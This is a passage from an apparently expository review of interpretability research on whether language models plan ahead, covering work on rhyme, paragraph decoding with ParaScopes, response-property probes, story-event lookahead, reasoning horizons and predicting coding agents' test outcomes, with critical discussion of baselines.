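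The objection is weaker against backward planning. Gemma 2 9B chose "sun" in "sun and rain" two words before the rhyme, and the steered signal from the end of the first line influenced that choice. A model could do this by rereading the first line's ending midway through the second and choosing a phrase that leads to a suitable word. It would then be preparing for a word it had not yet written, even if it had not chosen one when the line began.

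## Decoding the next paragraph from a single position

The rhyme experiments concern one word at the end of a line. Other researchers have tried to read more from the activations at a single position, first the next few tokens and later whole paragraphs and responses. Most of this work tests only what an outside tool can decode.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with the next few tokens in *Future Lens*. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model that continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The model computes its next prediction at "in", so the vector there has to favour "New". They wanted to know whether that vector also contains anything about "York".

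Their best method inserted the activation from "in" into an unrelated run of the model, whose prompt was ten adjustable vectors instead of text. It replaced the activation at the last of these vectors. They tuned the vectors on other texts to bring the model's later predictions as close as possible to the original ones. On new texts, this method predicted the token after next with an accuracy of over 48 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. Accuracy for that token was highest in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer, so information about the two tokens seems to be at least partly in different layers.

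These figures were obtained under favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The model also received the correct tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". Accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the text was, rising from 26 per cent where the model was least confident to 95 per cent where it was most confident. Pal and colleagues looked no more than four tokens ahead and didn't describe their findings as planning.

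### Moving a paragraph break into an empty prompt

A paragraph break is a natural place to look for a larger plan, because the model has finished one topic and must start another. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues found that patching the activations at a break transfers a good deal of information about the next paragraph. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) developed this into two methods and measured how much information each recovers.

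They also proposed that a model counts as planning at some scale, such as the paragraph, if information about the content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before the model writes it. This definition makes planning easy to test, and they say it leaves open how the model works. They warn that a powerful decoder may infer a plan that isn't there and that a weak one may miss a real plan.

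They had one model turn web pages into writing requests. Each request specified a document type, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then wrote a million documents, about ten million paragraphs in all. They saved its activations at the paragraph breaks and tried two ways of recovering the next paragraph from them.

The first, Continuation ParaScope, needs no training:

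1. Give the same model an empty prompt that consists of a start-of-text marker and a paragraph break.
2. Replace the residual stream at that break, in every layer, with the saved one.
3. Let the model write up to 128 tokens.

The model can no longer attend to the original request or the earlier paragraphs, so whatever it writes about them must come from the transplanted activations or from its general tendencies. The start of the paragraph is easy to reproduce because the transplant includes the last layer, so the first new token comes from the same probabilities as in the original run.

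The second method, TAE ParaScope (for "text auto-encoder"), uses SONAR, which turns a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers and back. Pochinkov and colleagues took the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps in the last 12 of the model's 28 layers at the paragraph break. They trained a linear map on 100,000 examples to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from these outputs. SONAR's decoder then turned the predicted vector into text. A more flexible, nonlinear map did no better, which makes it less likely that the map was working out much of the next paragraph's content itself rather than reading it from the model.

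### What "about five tokens" means

Pochinkov and colleagues compared each decoded paragraph with the real one using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

| What produced the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the model, from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 |
| the model, from the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
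| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 |
| the model, from the whole original context | 0.82 |
| SONAR, encoding and decoding the real paragraph | 0.94 |

Both methods score well above the empty prompt and close to the result with five tokens revealed, which is why the break is described as worth about five tokens. This means that a decoder with access to the break produces a paragraph about as similar to the real one as the model does when it sees only the first five tokens. It doesn't mean that either method recovers those tokens, or that the model plans five tokens ahead.

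Seeing the first five tokens helps much more for some paragraphs than for others. One real paragraph begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step", and anyone who sees the first five words can write something similar about managing migraines. Another begins "In conclusion, the concept of", which shows that the text is ending but not what it is about. Showing the model more than about 20 tokens of the paragraph barely raised its score, so the measure mostly reflects topic and type of text. Pochinkov and colleagues also point out that embedding models can give too much weight to a text's opening words.

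In a second comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged how well the decoded paragraphs matched the real ones in topic and in detail. TAE ParaScope's paragraphs were in the same or a related field 76 per cent of the time and Continuation ParaScope's 43 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the model with ten tokens revealed and 4 per cent for the empty prompt. But only 3 per cent of TAE paragraphs and 15 per cent of continuations shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 17 per cent for the model with five tokens revealed and 79 per cent with the whole context.

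The examples show the same pattern. For the migraine paragraph, TAE ParaScope produced text about "migraine disorders", while Continuation ParaScope produced text about sleep. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, TAE ParaScope generated a description of a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while Continuation ParaScope generated a template with "[Year]", "[Date]" and "[Location]" in place of the facts. For the paragraph that begins "In conclusion, the concept of", the real text continues with "meritocracy". Continuation ParaScope reproduced the opening words, but the rest of its output was about nothingness.

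The template and the paragraph about nothingness suggest that the break contained enough to start the right type of paragraph but not the particulars, which the model may normally get by attending to the earlier text. The wide gap between 0.43 and 0.82 fits this explanation, but it could also arise because a single transplanted position has too little influence on a long continuation, even if it contains the particulars.

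### When the next topic appears

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested which layers at the break carry the next paragraph's topic. They had a model with 42 layers write a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They then built hybrids of the two breaks, taking layers 1 to K from one run and the rest from the other, and let the model continue from each hybrid in an empty prompt. Finally, they compared the continuations with the original paragraphs on the two topics.

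The first 25 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05, while layers 25 to 35 changed it by 0.15 to 0.25. The last layer added about 0.1, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to its direct effect on the first new token. The topic therefore seems to depend mainly on layers 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the model, though the evidence comes from one pair of topics.

To find out when the next paragraph's topic appears, they used Gemma-2-9B, which treats a full stop and a paragraph break as separate tokens. They had it write 20 pairs of paragraphs on different topics and applied Continuation ParaScope at each of the ten positions before and after the break. The continuations' average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one pair, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture.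 Just before the break, the continuations still resembled the blockchain paragraph, and at the break they switched to architecture.

This is evidence that the model does not carry a plan for the second paragraph while it writes the first. However, the method could miss such a plan. A model that starts from a mid-sentence activation will first continue that sentence, and may never reach the next topic even if the activation contains it.

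Another experiment reduces this problem by replacing tokens near the real break with artificial breaks. The continuations' similarity to the second paragraph was 0.62 at the original break, 0.45 when the artificial break came five tokens earlier, and 0.31 when it came five tokens later. The results varied widely between examples, but evidently the model could often retrieve the next topic before the first paragraph had ended, if a break prompted it.

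The model could have retrieved the next topic from the request. In the layer experiment, the prompt named both topics and their order, so at the break the model only had to work out that the first was finished and attend to the second. The state at the break favours architecture over blockchain, so it does more than summarise the text so far. But this forward-looking information doesn't require the model to have decided anything about the next paragraph that the prompt hadn't already specified.

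### Outlines of whole documents

If a model planned a whole document in advance, the end of the request would be the natural place to look for the plan. Pochinkov and colleagues had a larger Llama model summarise each finished document as a short outline, then used SONAR to encode the outline as a vector. They trained a linear map to predict that vector from the activations at the line break after the request.

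The decoded outlines matched the real subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but only 24 per cent shared even minimal details. For a document about student loans, the decoder produced a list that began with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and kept repeating "Increased Expenditure". It turned an outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, into one about "small-scale dinosaurs".

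The subject matches are weak evidence of planning, because the requests already contained a title and a list of topics. The missing details don't show that the model had no outline, since it could have stored one in a form that a linear map can't read, or across several positions. Some of the loss may also come from SONAR, which Duquenne and colleagues designed for sentences. Pochinkov and colleagues cite the Gemma result and lean towards thinking that this 3-billion-parameter model doesn't plan at that scale. That seems plausible for a model of this size, but it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

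### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, reached a much stronger conclusion from the end of the prompt. They trained small probes to predict six properties of a response before the model had written any of it:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal would appear in a story
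- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question, after first giving an explanation
- whether the answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. It fell to 0.64 when they applied the probe to a different set of prompts. For the number of reasoning steps, the figures were 0.82 and 0.66. Probes also beat chance on the other four properties. They conclude that the models plan at least part of their whole response as soon as they have processed the prompt. As in *ParaScopes*, successful decoding is the criterion for planning.

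Dong and colleagues required the property they probed for to be independent of the next token. If a model answers yes-or-no questions in either French or English, a probe can distinguish "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" by detecting only the language of the first token, which is not evidence of a plan. To avoid this, they asked for an explanation before the answer, for instance, and discarded stories in which the animal was one of the first two words.

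This doesn't rule out shortcuts through the prompt. A complicated maths problem usually needs more steps than a simple one, whether or not the model has worked any of them out. One multiple-choice question asks where someone who wants to be around people might go, and the answer is "populated areas". A model that understands the question may represent the right option as soon as it has finished reading. That resembles the earlier example of a model representing Austin at the word "Texas", and doesn't show that the model has prepared an explanation leading to the answer.

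Another difficulty is that the test scores may cover more than what was decodable at the end of the prompt. To get more examples, Dong and colleagues also cut responses off several tokens before the key word and recorded the activations there. In a story that introduces "a chatty parrot", the cut might come shortly before the parrot appears, when the choice of animal is much narrower. They kept each original example and its shortened versions together when they divided the data for training and testing, so the test set may include these easier cases.

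Separate tests during generation suggest that the early positions did contain information about the later text. Accuracy in predicting a story's animal was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again near the animal's name. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model forming a global plan, writing locally and then returning to the plan. A simpler possibility is that the end of the prompt combines clues about the story, positions in the middle encode other words, and the text just before the name narrows the options.

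They also found that models were poor at estimating the length of their own answers when asked, and took this as a sign that models plan more than they can report. But the probe was trained on many prompts paired with actual lengths, while the chat models had to estimate without such examples. The probe's advantage may therefore reflect its training as much as a hidden plan. Dong and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the decoded information influences what the model writes.

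### Replacing the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment, described earlier, was such a test. They swapped the activations at the final prompt position between two stories, but the model rarely wrote the other story's animal and in most cases still wrote its original one. This result is stronger than the success rate alone suggests because they swapped the activations in every layer, so they didn't have to guess which layers held the information. The swap also forced the first token of the new sentence to come from the other story.

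When the animal did change, the new one often belonged to neither story. A disturbance could cause this without transferring a plan. Llama-3 8B, the only model tested in both studies, responded more strongly than the others but still seldom switched to the intended animal.

Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the sentences show any preparation for the animal. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", but a cat or a squirrel could also be small and curious. The model could have written "a small, curious" without having chosen a fox, so the story task, like the Austin sentence, creates little need for backward planning.

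In Continuation ParaScope, the activations at one position do change what the model writes, but they are transplanted into an empty prompt, where they are the only source of a topic. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, the model could still attend to the original story, and apparently relied on it. Continuation ParaScope therefore shows that the model can use the activations at the break, but not that it depends on them when the rest of the text is available. Similarly, in Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, replacing the activations at a line break usually had no effect as long as the model could attend to the original rhyme word.

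### Length as a property of the whole response

The evidence for length has since improved. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, which are less able to compute the answer themselves, and checked how much they could predict from the prompt's text alone. On school maths problems, always guessing the median length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A predictor that used the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced this to 50.5, and the probe at the end of the prompt reduced it to 42.3. Simple features of the text therefore accounted for half of the probe's advantage over guessing the median, and a better text-based predictor might account for more.

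The exact length isn't fixed at that point. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem, an answer typically differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. Probes that read every position while the model was writing usually predicted the remaining length better than counting down from the first estimate, so the states during the answer contained new information about its length. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. The model may have represented that more work was coming, or the probe may only have learned to associate "Wait" with long answers.

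They also found that adding the probe's direction to Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream made its answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. This effect on the output goes further than Dong and colleagues' evidence, but the test covered one model and one set of problems, at a layer chosen after trying three. The direction might make the model more verbose in general, which would affect the whole response without fixing the content of any sentence in it.

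### A plan for the paragraph or a topic from the prompt

Tools that turn activations into text can succeed by recovering the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined several such tools, including Patchscopes, the transplanting method that inspired Continuation ParaScope. The test questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored an average of 0.64 when given just the input text and the question. A version trained to answer from activations also scored 0.64, and Patchscopes scored 0.38. Li and colleagues could often reconstruct the input from the activations well enough to answer the questions from the reconstruction. When the model interpreting the activations contained facts that the model under study lacked, its answers tended to draw on those facts.

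A ParaScope could work in a similar way. If the break contains little more than "an article about migraines, near the end", Llama can write a plausible closing paragraph about migraines from that alone, and SONAR's linear map can learn which kinds of paragraph usually follow such a state. The empty prompt is too weak a baseline to rule this out because it contains no topic at all. Revealing five tokens gives a sense of scale but doesn't show where the information came from. *Using Base-LCM to Monitor LLMs* predicts paragraphs written by the same Llama model from earlier text alone, with an average similarity of 0.53, but this score compares SONAR vectors, so it can't be compared with the 0.55 for TAE ParaScope.

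The same case is a problem for defining planning as decodability. When a request contains the word "migraine", a decoder can use the activations at that word to predict that later paragraphs will be about migraines, before the model has written anything. Under this definition, the model has planned those paragraphs just by reading the request. Requiring the decoder to predict better than is possible from the text alone would help, but it still would not show that the model uses the information the decoder finds.

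The Gemma experiment is the best evidence that something more specific happens at a break, because the state there favours the topic due next over the one just finished. To test for a plan of the paragraph itself, researchers would need to hold the topic fixed. If they sampled two continuations of the same migraine article, one about diet and one about sleep, the activations at the break would be identical because the text before it is identical. Any difference between the paragraphs would have to come from the random choice of tokens afterwards, so the state at the break could fix only what the two have in common. To find a more detailed plan, an experimenter would have to change that state while leaving the earlier text in place, and see whether the paragraph turned from diet to sleep.

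## Story events and reasoning steps as tests of how far ahead models look

A decoder that predicts a paragraph about migraines may only be detecting the word "migraine" in the request. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* by giving every model the same request, "Write a long story", which names no topic. They also tried to predict events (developments that change a character, a relationship or the world of the story) rather than the tokens or topics that earlier work looked for.

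They collected 500 stories from each of four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then marked 23,355 events in the 2,000 stories, about 12 per story, and gave each event one or more of three labels:

- internal, for a change in what a character thinks, feels or wants
- social, for a change in a relationship or a social structure
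- world-state, for a change in the physical surroundings or in who owns what

These labels fit any plot, so a single probe can learn from all of a model's stories. To check the labelling, three people reviewed 30 of the OLMo stories. A majority accepted 92 per cent of the marked events, compared with 5 per cent of the descriptive passages and 29 per cent of the minor actions that the researchers had mixed in. The reviewers agreed fairly well with GPT-6 Sol on the labels, but least on "internal". Nobody checked the other three models' stories in this way.

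Jung and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of each event and trained linear probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They scored the probes by average precision, which is 1 when a predictor ranks every event that has a label above every event that doesn't, and equals the label's frequency when it treats all events alike. For the next event, the probes averaged between 0.64 and 0.75 across the three labels, while label frequency alone gave 0.43 to 0.47. The probes stayed significantly better than label frequency for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma, which is most of a story.

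### Comparing the activations with the text

A probe can easily beat predictions based on label frequency, because the story so far often suggests what kind of event comes next. If two friends have quarrelled through the first six events, any reader can predict that more social events will probably follow. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model, Google's gemini-embedding-2, computes from the story up to the same character. One of their two main text predictors used an embedding of the whole story so far, and the other averaged the embeddings of chunks split at the ends of events. They credited the activations with an advantage only if probes trained on them significantly beat both text predictors.

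| Model | Label frequency | Better main text predictor | Last three sentences | Activations | Lead over main text predictors, next event | Same lead, two events ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.081 | 0.008 |

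(The first four columns of scores are for the next event.)

In all four models, the activations passed this test for the next event but not for any later one. For later events, the text predictors often did better than the activations. Five events ahead in Mistral's stories, the better text predictor led by 0.057. The finding that event types are decodable four or more events ahead is therefore mostly evidence that stories are predictable, and little evidence that the models had prepared those events.

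The advantage for the next event is also easy to over-interpret. It shows only that a linear probe can extract information about that event more easily from the activations than from these embeddings. In principle, a text predictor could always match the activations by running the same model on the story.

That could happen without any plan. An embedding model learns to represent what a text is about, while the activations of the model writing the story may reflect how it tends to continue stories. An embedding of a long text may also capture the latest details less precisely. In three of the four models, embedding only the last three sentences worked better than either main text predictor, but still not as well as using the activations. A stronger text predictor, such as a language model trained to forecast events in these stories, might close the rest of the gap.

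Next-word prediction might also explain part of the lead, since the activations at the end of an event help predict the words that follow. The next event usually starts later, after an average gap of 344 characters (about 60 words), but the first few of those words may already point towards it. Jung and colleagues accept that their probes may be detecting "breadcrumbs", features that help predict the next token and happen to be informative about later ones.

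A tie with the text at longer distances doesn't rule out a plan either. Three broad labels describe a plot only crudely, and the data allow for a small advantage that the test couldn't confirm. For OLMo two events ahead, the 95 per cent interval for the advantage runs from −0.002 to 0.053.

### Steering a story towards social events

Jung and colleagues then tested whether the direction their probe had found could change a story. They took the weights w of the probe for a social next event and divided each by σ, the usual spread of that activation, because they had trained the probe on rescaled activations. This gave a direction of length 1:

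v = (w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

They added v to the residual stream in one layer, at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the story. They set its strength as a multiple of how much activations normally vary along v.

In OLMo, steering at 16 times the normal variation raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24.4. The average story went from 3.6 social events to 4.6 with positive steering and 1.4 with negative steering. A random direction of the same strength also lowered the share, by 6.6 points, so general disturbance may explain part of the negative effect, but it can't explain the positive one. At twice this strength both effects were larger, but 7 of the 100 stories with positive steering contained no events.

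The method failed in Gemma, although Gemma had the highest probe scores. At 8 times the normal variation, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and GPT-6 Sol judged that 22 of 30 stories had broken down with positive steering and 29 of 30 with negative steering. At higher strengths, all the stories broke down. A direction that predicts the next event well may therefore be useless for controlling it, at least with this procedure. These Gemma results come from a pilot study, after which the researchers chose OLMo for the main experiment. The main experiment's 100 random seeds included the pilot's 30, so the larger OLMo result isn't an independent confirmation.

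Even the OLMo result is weak evidence of planning. The steering pushed the model towards relationships at every token, which would produce more quarrels and reconciliations even if the model chose each event only when it began writing it. Positive steering at 16 times the normal variation also made internal and world-state events less common, so its effect was not limited to relationship events. To show that the model had prepared a particular event, the researchers would have to change the activations at the end of one event and find that the next event changed.

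### When the answer to a problem becomes readable

A story's next event partly depends on random choices the software has not yet made, so a probe may fail because there is nothing to find. A reasoning problem with one right answer is a cleaner test because the prompt already determines the answer, and a probe can show when the model has worked it out. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 tasks while models wrote a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model reasons more briefly and regularly, so they treated its results as an upper bound on planning.

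Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes an activation h through a small trained network and then through the model's own final conversion into token probabilities:

p = softmax(GeLU(hA) B L)

A and B are trained matrices, GeLU is a nonlinear function, and L is the model's output matrix, which stays fixed. The nonlinear step makes this probe more flexible than a linear one, so a null result is stronger evidence that the information being probed for is absent.

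One of the tasks, Parity, asks whether a given digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. If the digit is 3 and the sequence is 3, 8, 3, 3, 1, 3, the answer changes from odd to even to odd to even as the 3s are counted. A model that reasons in writing goes through the sequence one digit at a time. When only one digit was left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Once the models had counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B.

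The prompt contained every digit, but there was no sign of the answer until the written count was complete. This fits the models' near-chance accuracy on Parity questions without a chain of thought. In another task, Cycle, the prompt lists connections that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model must decide whether two points belong to the same loop. The answer became readable only after the written steps had traced a complete path or loop.

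On commonsense questions and the MMLU exam, which depend on knowledge, the probe by contrast beat chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. But it was less accurate than Qwen3-32B answering directly with no reasoning, so Xu and colleagues regard the early signal as a rough impression of the answer, without a worked-out path to it. The probe may be less accurate partly because it reads only one position, while the model can use all of them. When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within five tokens, the model skipped it on 16.2 per cent of the commonsense questions, 12.4 per cent of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Early impressions may also explain why Dong and colleagues could predict multiple-choice answers from the end of the prompt.

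Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the next eight tokens of the reasoning. In the trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the first two tokens. Accuracy then declined, as it did in Ma and Rui's eight-token control on ordinary text, but it declined less on Parity and Cycle, where the written steps follow a fixed pattern. The total length of the reasoning was also predictable on Parity, but only because longer sequences take longer to count and the sequence's length is visible in the prompt. Predictions of length were poor on Cycle, where it depends on how far apart the two points are.

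Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" planning horizon. The evidence is good that models do not plan their results far ahead, but weaker that they do not plan their methods. A model could start a Parity problem with a settled procedure, such as checking each digit in turn, without having computed the final count. The regular wording of its steps would be consistent with such a plan, but a probe for the final answer would not detect the plan.

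### Measuring shared information with codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that the horizon depends on the task, using small models that they trained from scratch on one kind of data at a time. To compress activations into codes, they use an encoder network that turns a block of activations into a vector r. The code Z is the number of the nearest entry eₖ in a learned list:

Z = the k that minimises ‖r − eₖ‖²

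A second network has to rebuild the activations from that entry, so the codes keep the main differences between blocks and lose fine detail. The researchers compute one code, A, from the activations at every position in the prompt and in every layer except the last. They compute another, B, from the last layer at a later position, where the model is about to choose a token. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

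I(A; B) = Σₐ Σᵦ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If each code has two equally likely values and one always determines the other, the total is 1 bit. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide the totals by the largest value in each experiment, so their results show how the information changes with distance but not how much there is.

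One set of models learned an artificial grammar, in which local rules largely determine which token can follow. The shared information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. Another set had to find a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal, given a list of connections in random order. On paths of four nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate node, which is next to the goal, than with the first. We would expect this if the model worked backwards. On paths of six nodes, the information stayed fairly high along the whole path.

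However, the experiment has no text-only baseline. The prompt's code covers the lowest layers, where activations are still close to the tokens, so it may share information with a later choice simply because it records the connections listed in the prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that these connections leave less uncertainty about the node next to the goal. The contrast between grammar and path-finding is real, but part of it may come from how much each prompt reveals about the later tokens.

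Their test for alternatives controls for this better. Each puzzle contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. Using only the puzzles the model solved, the researchers compared how much information the prompt's code shared with the correct path the model didn't write and with the decoy. Since the prompt lists the connections of both, a code that merely recorded them should share as much information with one as with the other.

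| Training | Ratio, 4-node paths | Accuracy | Ratio, 6-node paths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models represented something about the route they did not take, much as Haiku represented "habit" before it wrote "rabbit". They may have done this without weighing one route against the other, because finding any correct path requires working out which nodes lead to the goal, and that work may cover both routes at once.

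Multi-token training raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60 to 85 per cent but changed the pattern of shared information only slightly. Across all the tasks, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. A model can evidently become much better at a task where looking ahead helps without a clear change in this measure of how far ahead it looks.

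For natural text, they measured how far back a prediction reaches. In an eight-layer model trained on web pages, the choice of the next token shared the most information with the later layers and the latest 16 tokens, and most of that came from the final position alone. Earlier text still contributed. These results don't give a planning horizon for ordinary prose that we could compare with the other two.

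### Predicting a coding agent's edits

The longest horizon in this literature comes from work on coding agents, language models that work on software by repeatedly reading files, changing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on problems from two benchmarks. They tested the code after every edit and trained linear probes to predict from the agent's activations whether the code would pass all its tests k steps later.

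Silva and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the two benchmarks, the best probes for Laguna scored about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current code, and about 0.55 and 0.65 for the code 25 steps ahead. The researchers conclude that agents represent the outcome of their edits up to roughly 25 steps in advance. The typical run had 52 steps and 36,000 tokens, so 25 steps are roughly 17,000 tokens, compared with seven words for Haiku's planned rhyme.

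This number is hard to interpret because of how the steps were labelled. Silva and colleagues applied each test result to every step until the next edit, and the median run contained only two edits. The code 25 steps ahead may therefore be the code the agent already has, in which case the probe only has to detect the current test result. They don't report separate results for cases where the agent edited the code in between. Before the first edit, the code still has the bug that the agent is supposed to fix, so a probe could also score better by detecting how far the run has progressed. Their control, which retrained the probes on shuffled labels, shows that the probes weren't just memorising, but it doesn't rule out either shortcut.

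### Could task difficulty explain the result?

A probe could predict working code 25 steps ahead by detecting that a bug is easy to fix, whether or not the agent had planned the fix. Silva and colleagues put all the runs on a given task into either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't memorise which tasks the agent solves, but it could still learn what an easy task looks like. Their results are consistent with this, because the scores stop falling at about 25 steps ahead and remain at about 0.52 and 0.60 up to 50 steps ahead. One would expect a plan to become less informative with distance, but a task's difficulty stays the same throughout a run.

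*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much task difficulty can contribute to a predictor's AUC, using two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates gives every attempt at the same task the same score. Its AUC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, even though it doesn't separate successful attempts from failed ones within either task.

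They then used Silva and colleagues' runs, which include ten attempts by each model at each of 500 tasks. They trained linear probes on the activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to predict whether the run would succeed, and compared only attempts at the same task. The average AUC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna, almost exactly the 0.5 expected by chance. When they instead pooled all of Laguna's tasks, three simple measures of the run's length so far predicted success better than the best probe.

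This doesn't directly refute Silva and colleagues. The probes covered only the early part of each run, and their target was the final outcome, which may lie much further ahead than 25 steps. They could also have missed a small effect, since the Laguna data were only sufficient to reliably detect a same-task AUC of about 0.55 or more. Attempts do become easier to tell apart later in a run, and a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour reached 0.656 when it had the complete run. But the early activations barely helped to separate good attempts from bad ones, and they should have helped more if they contained a detailed forecast of the program the agent would write.

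The text of a run is no more informative at this stage. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 runs by other coding agents and trained a small language model to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens. In their main collection, agents had already run tests in 88 per cent of the runs still in progress at that point, and had edited code in 33 per cent. For attempts at the same task, the model's AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.
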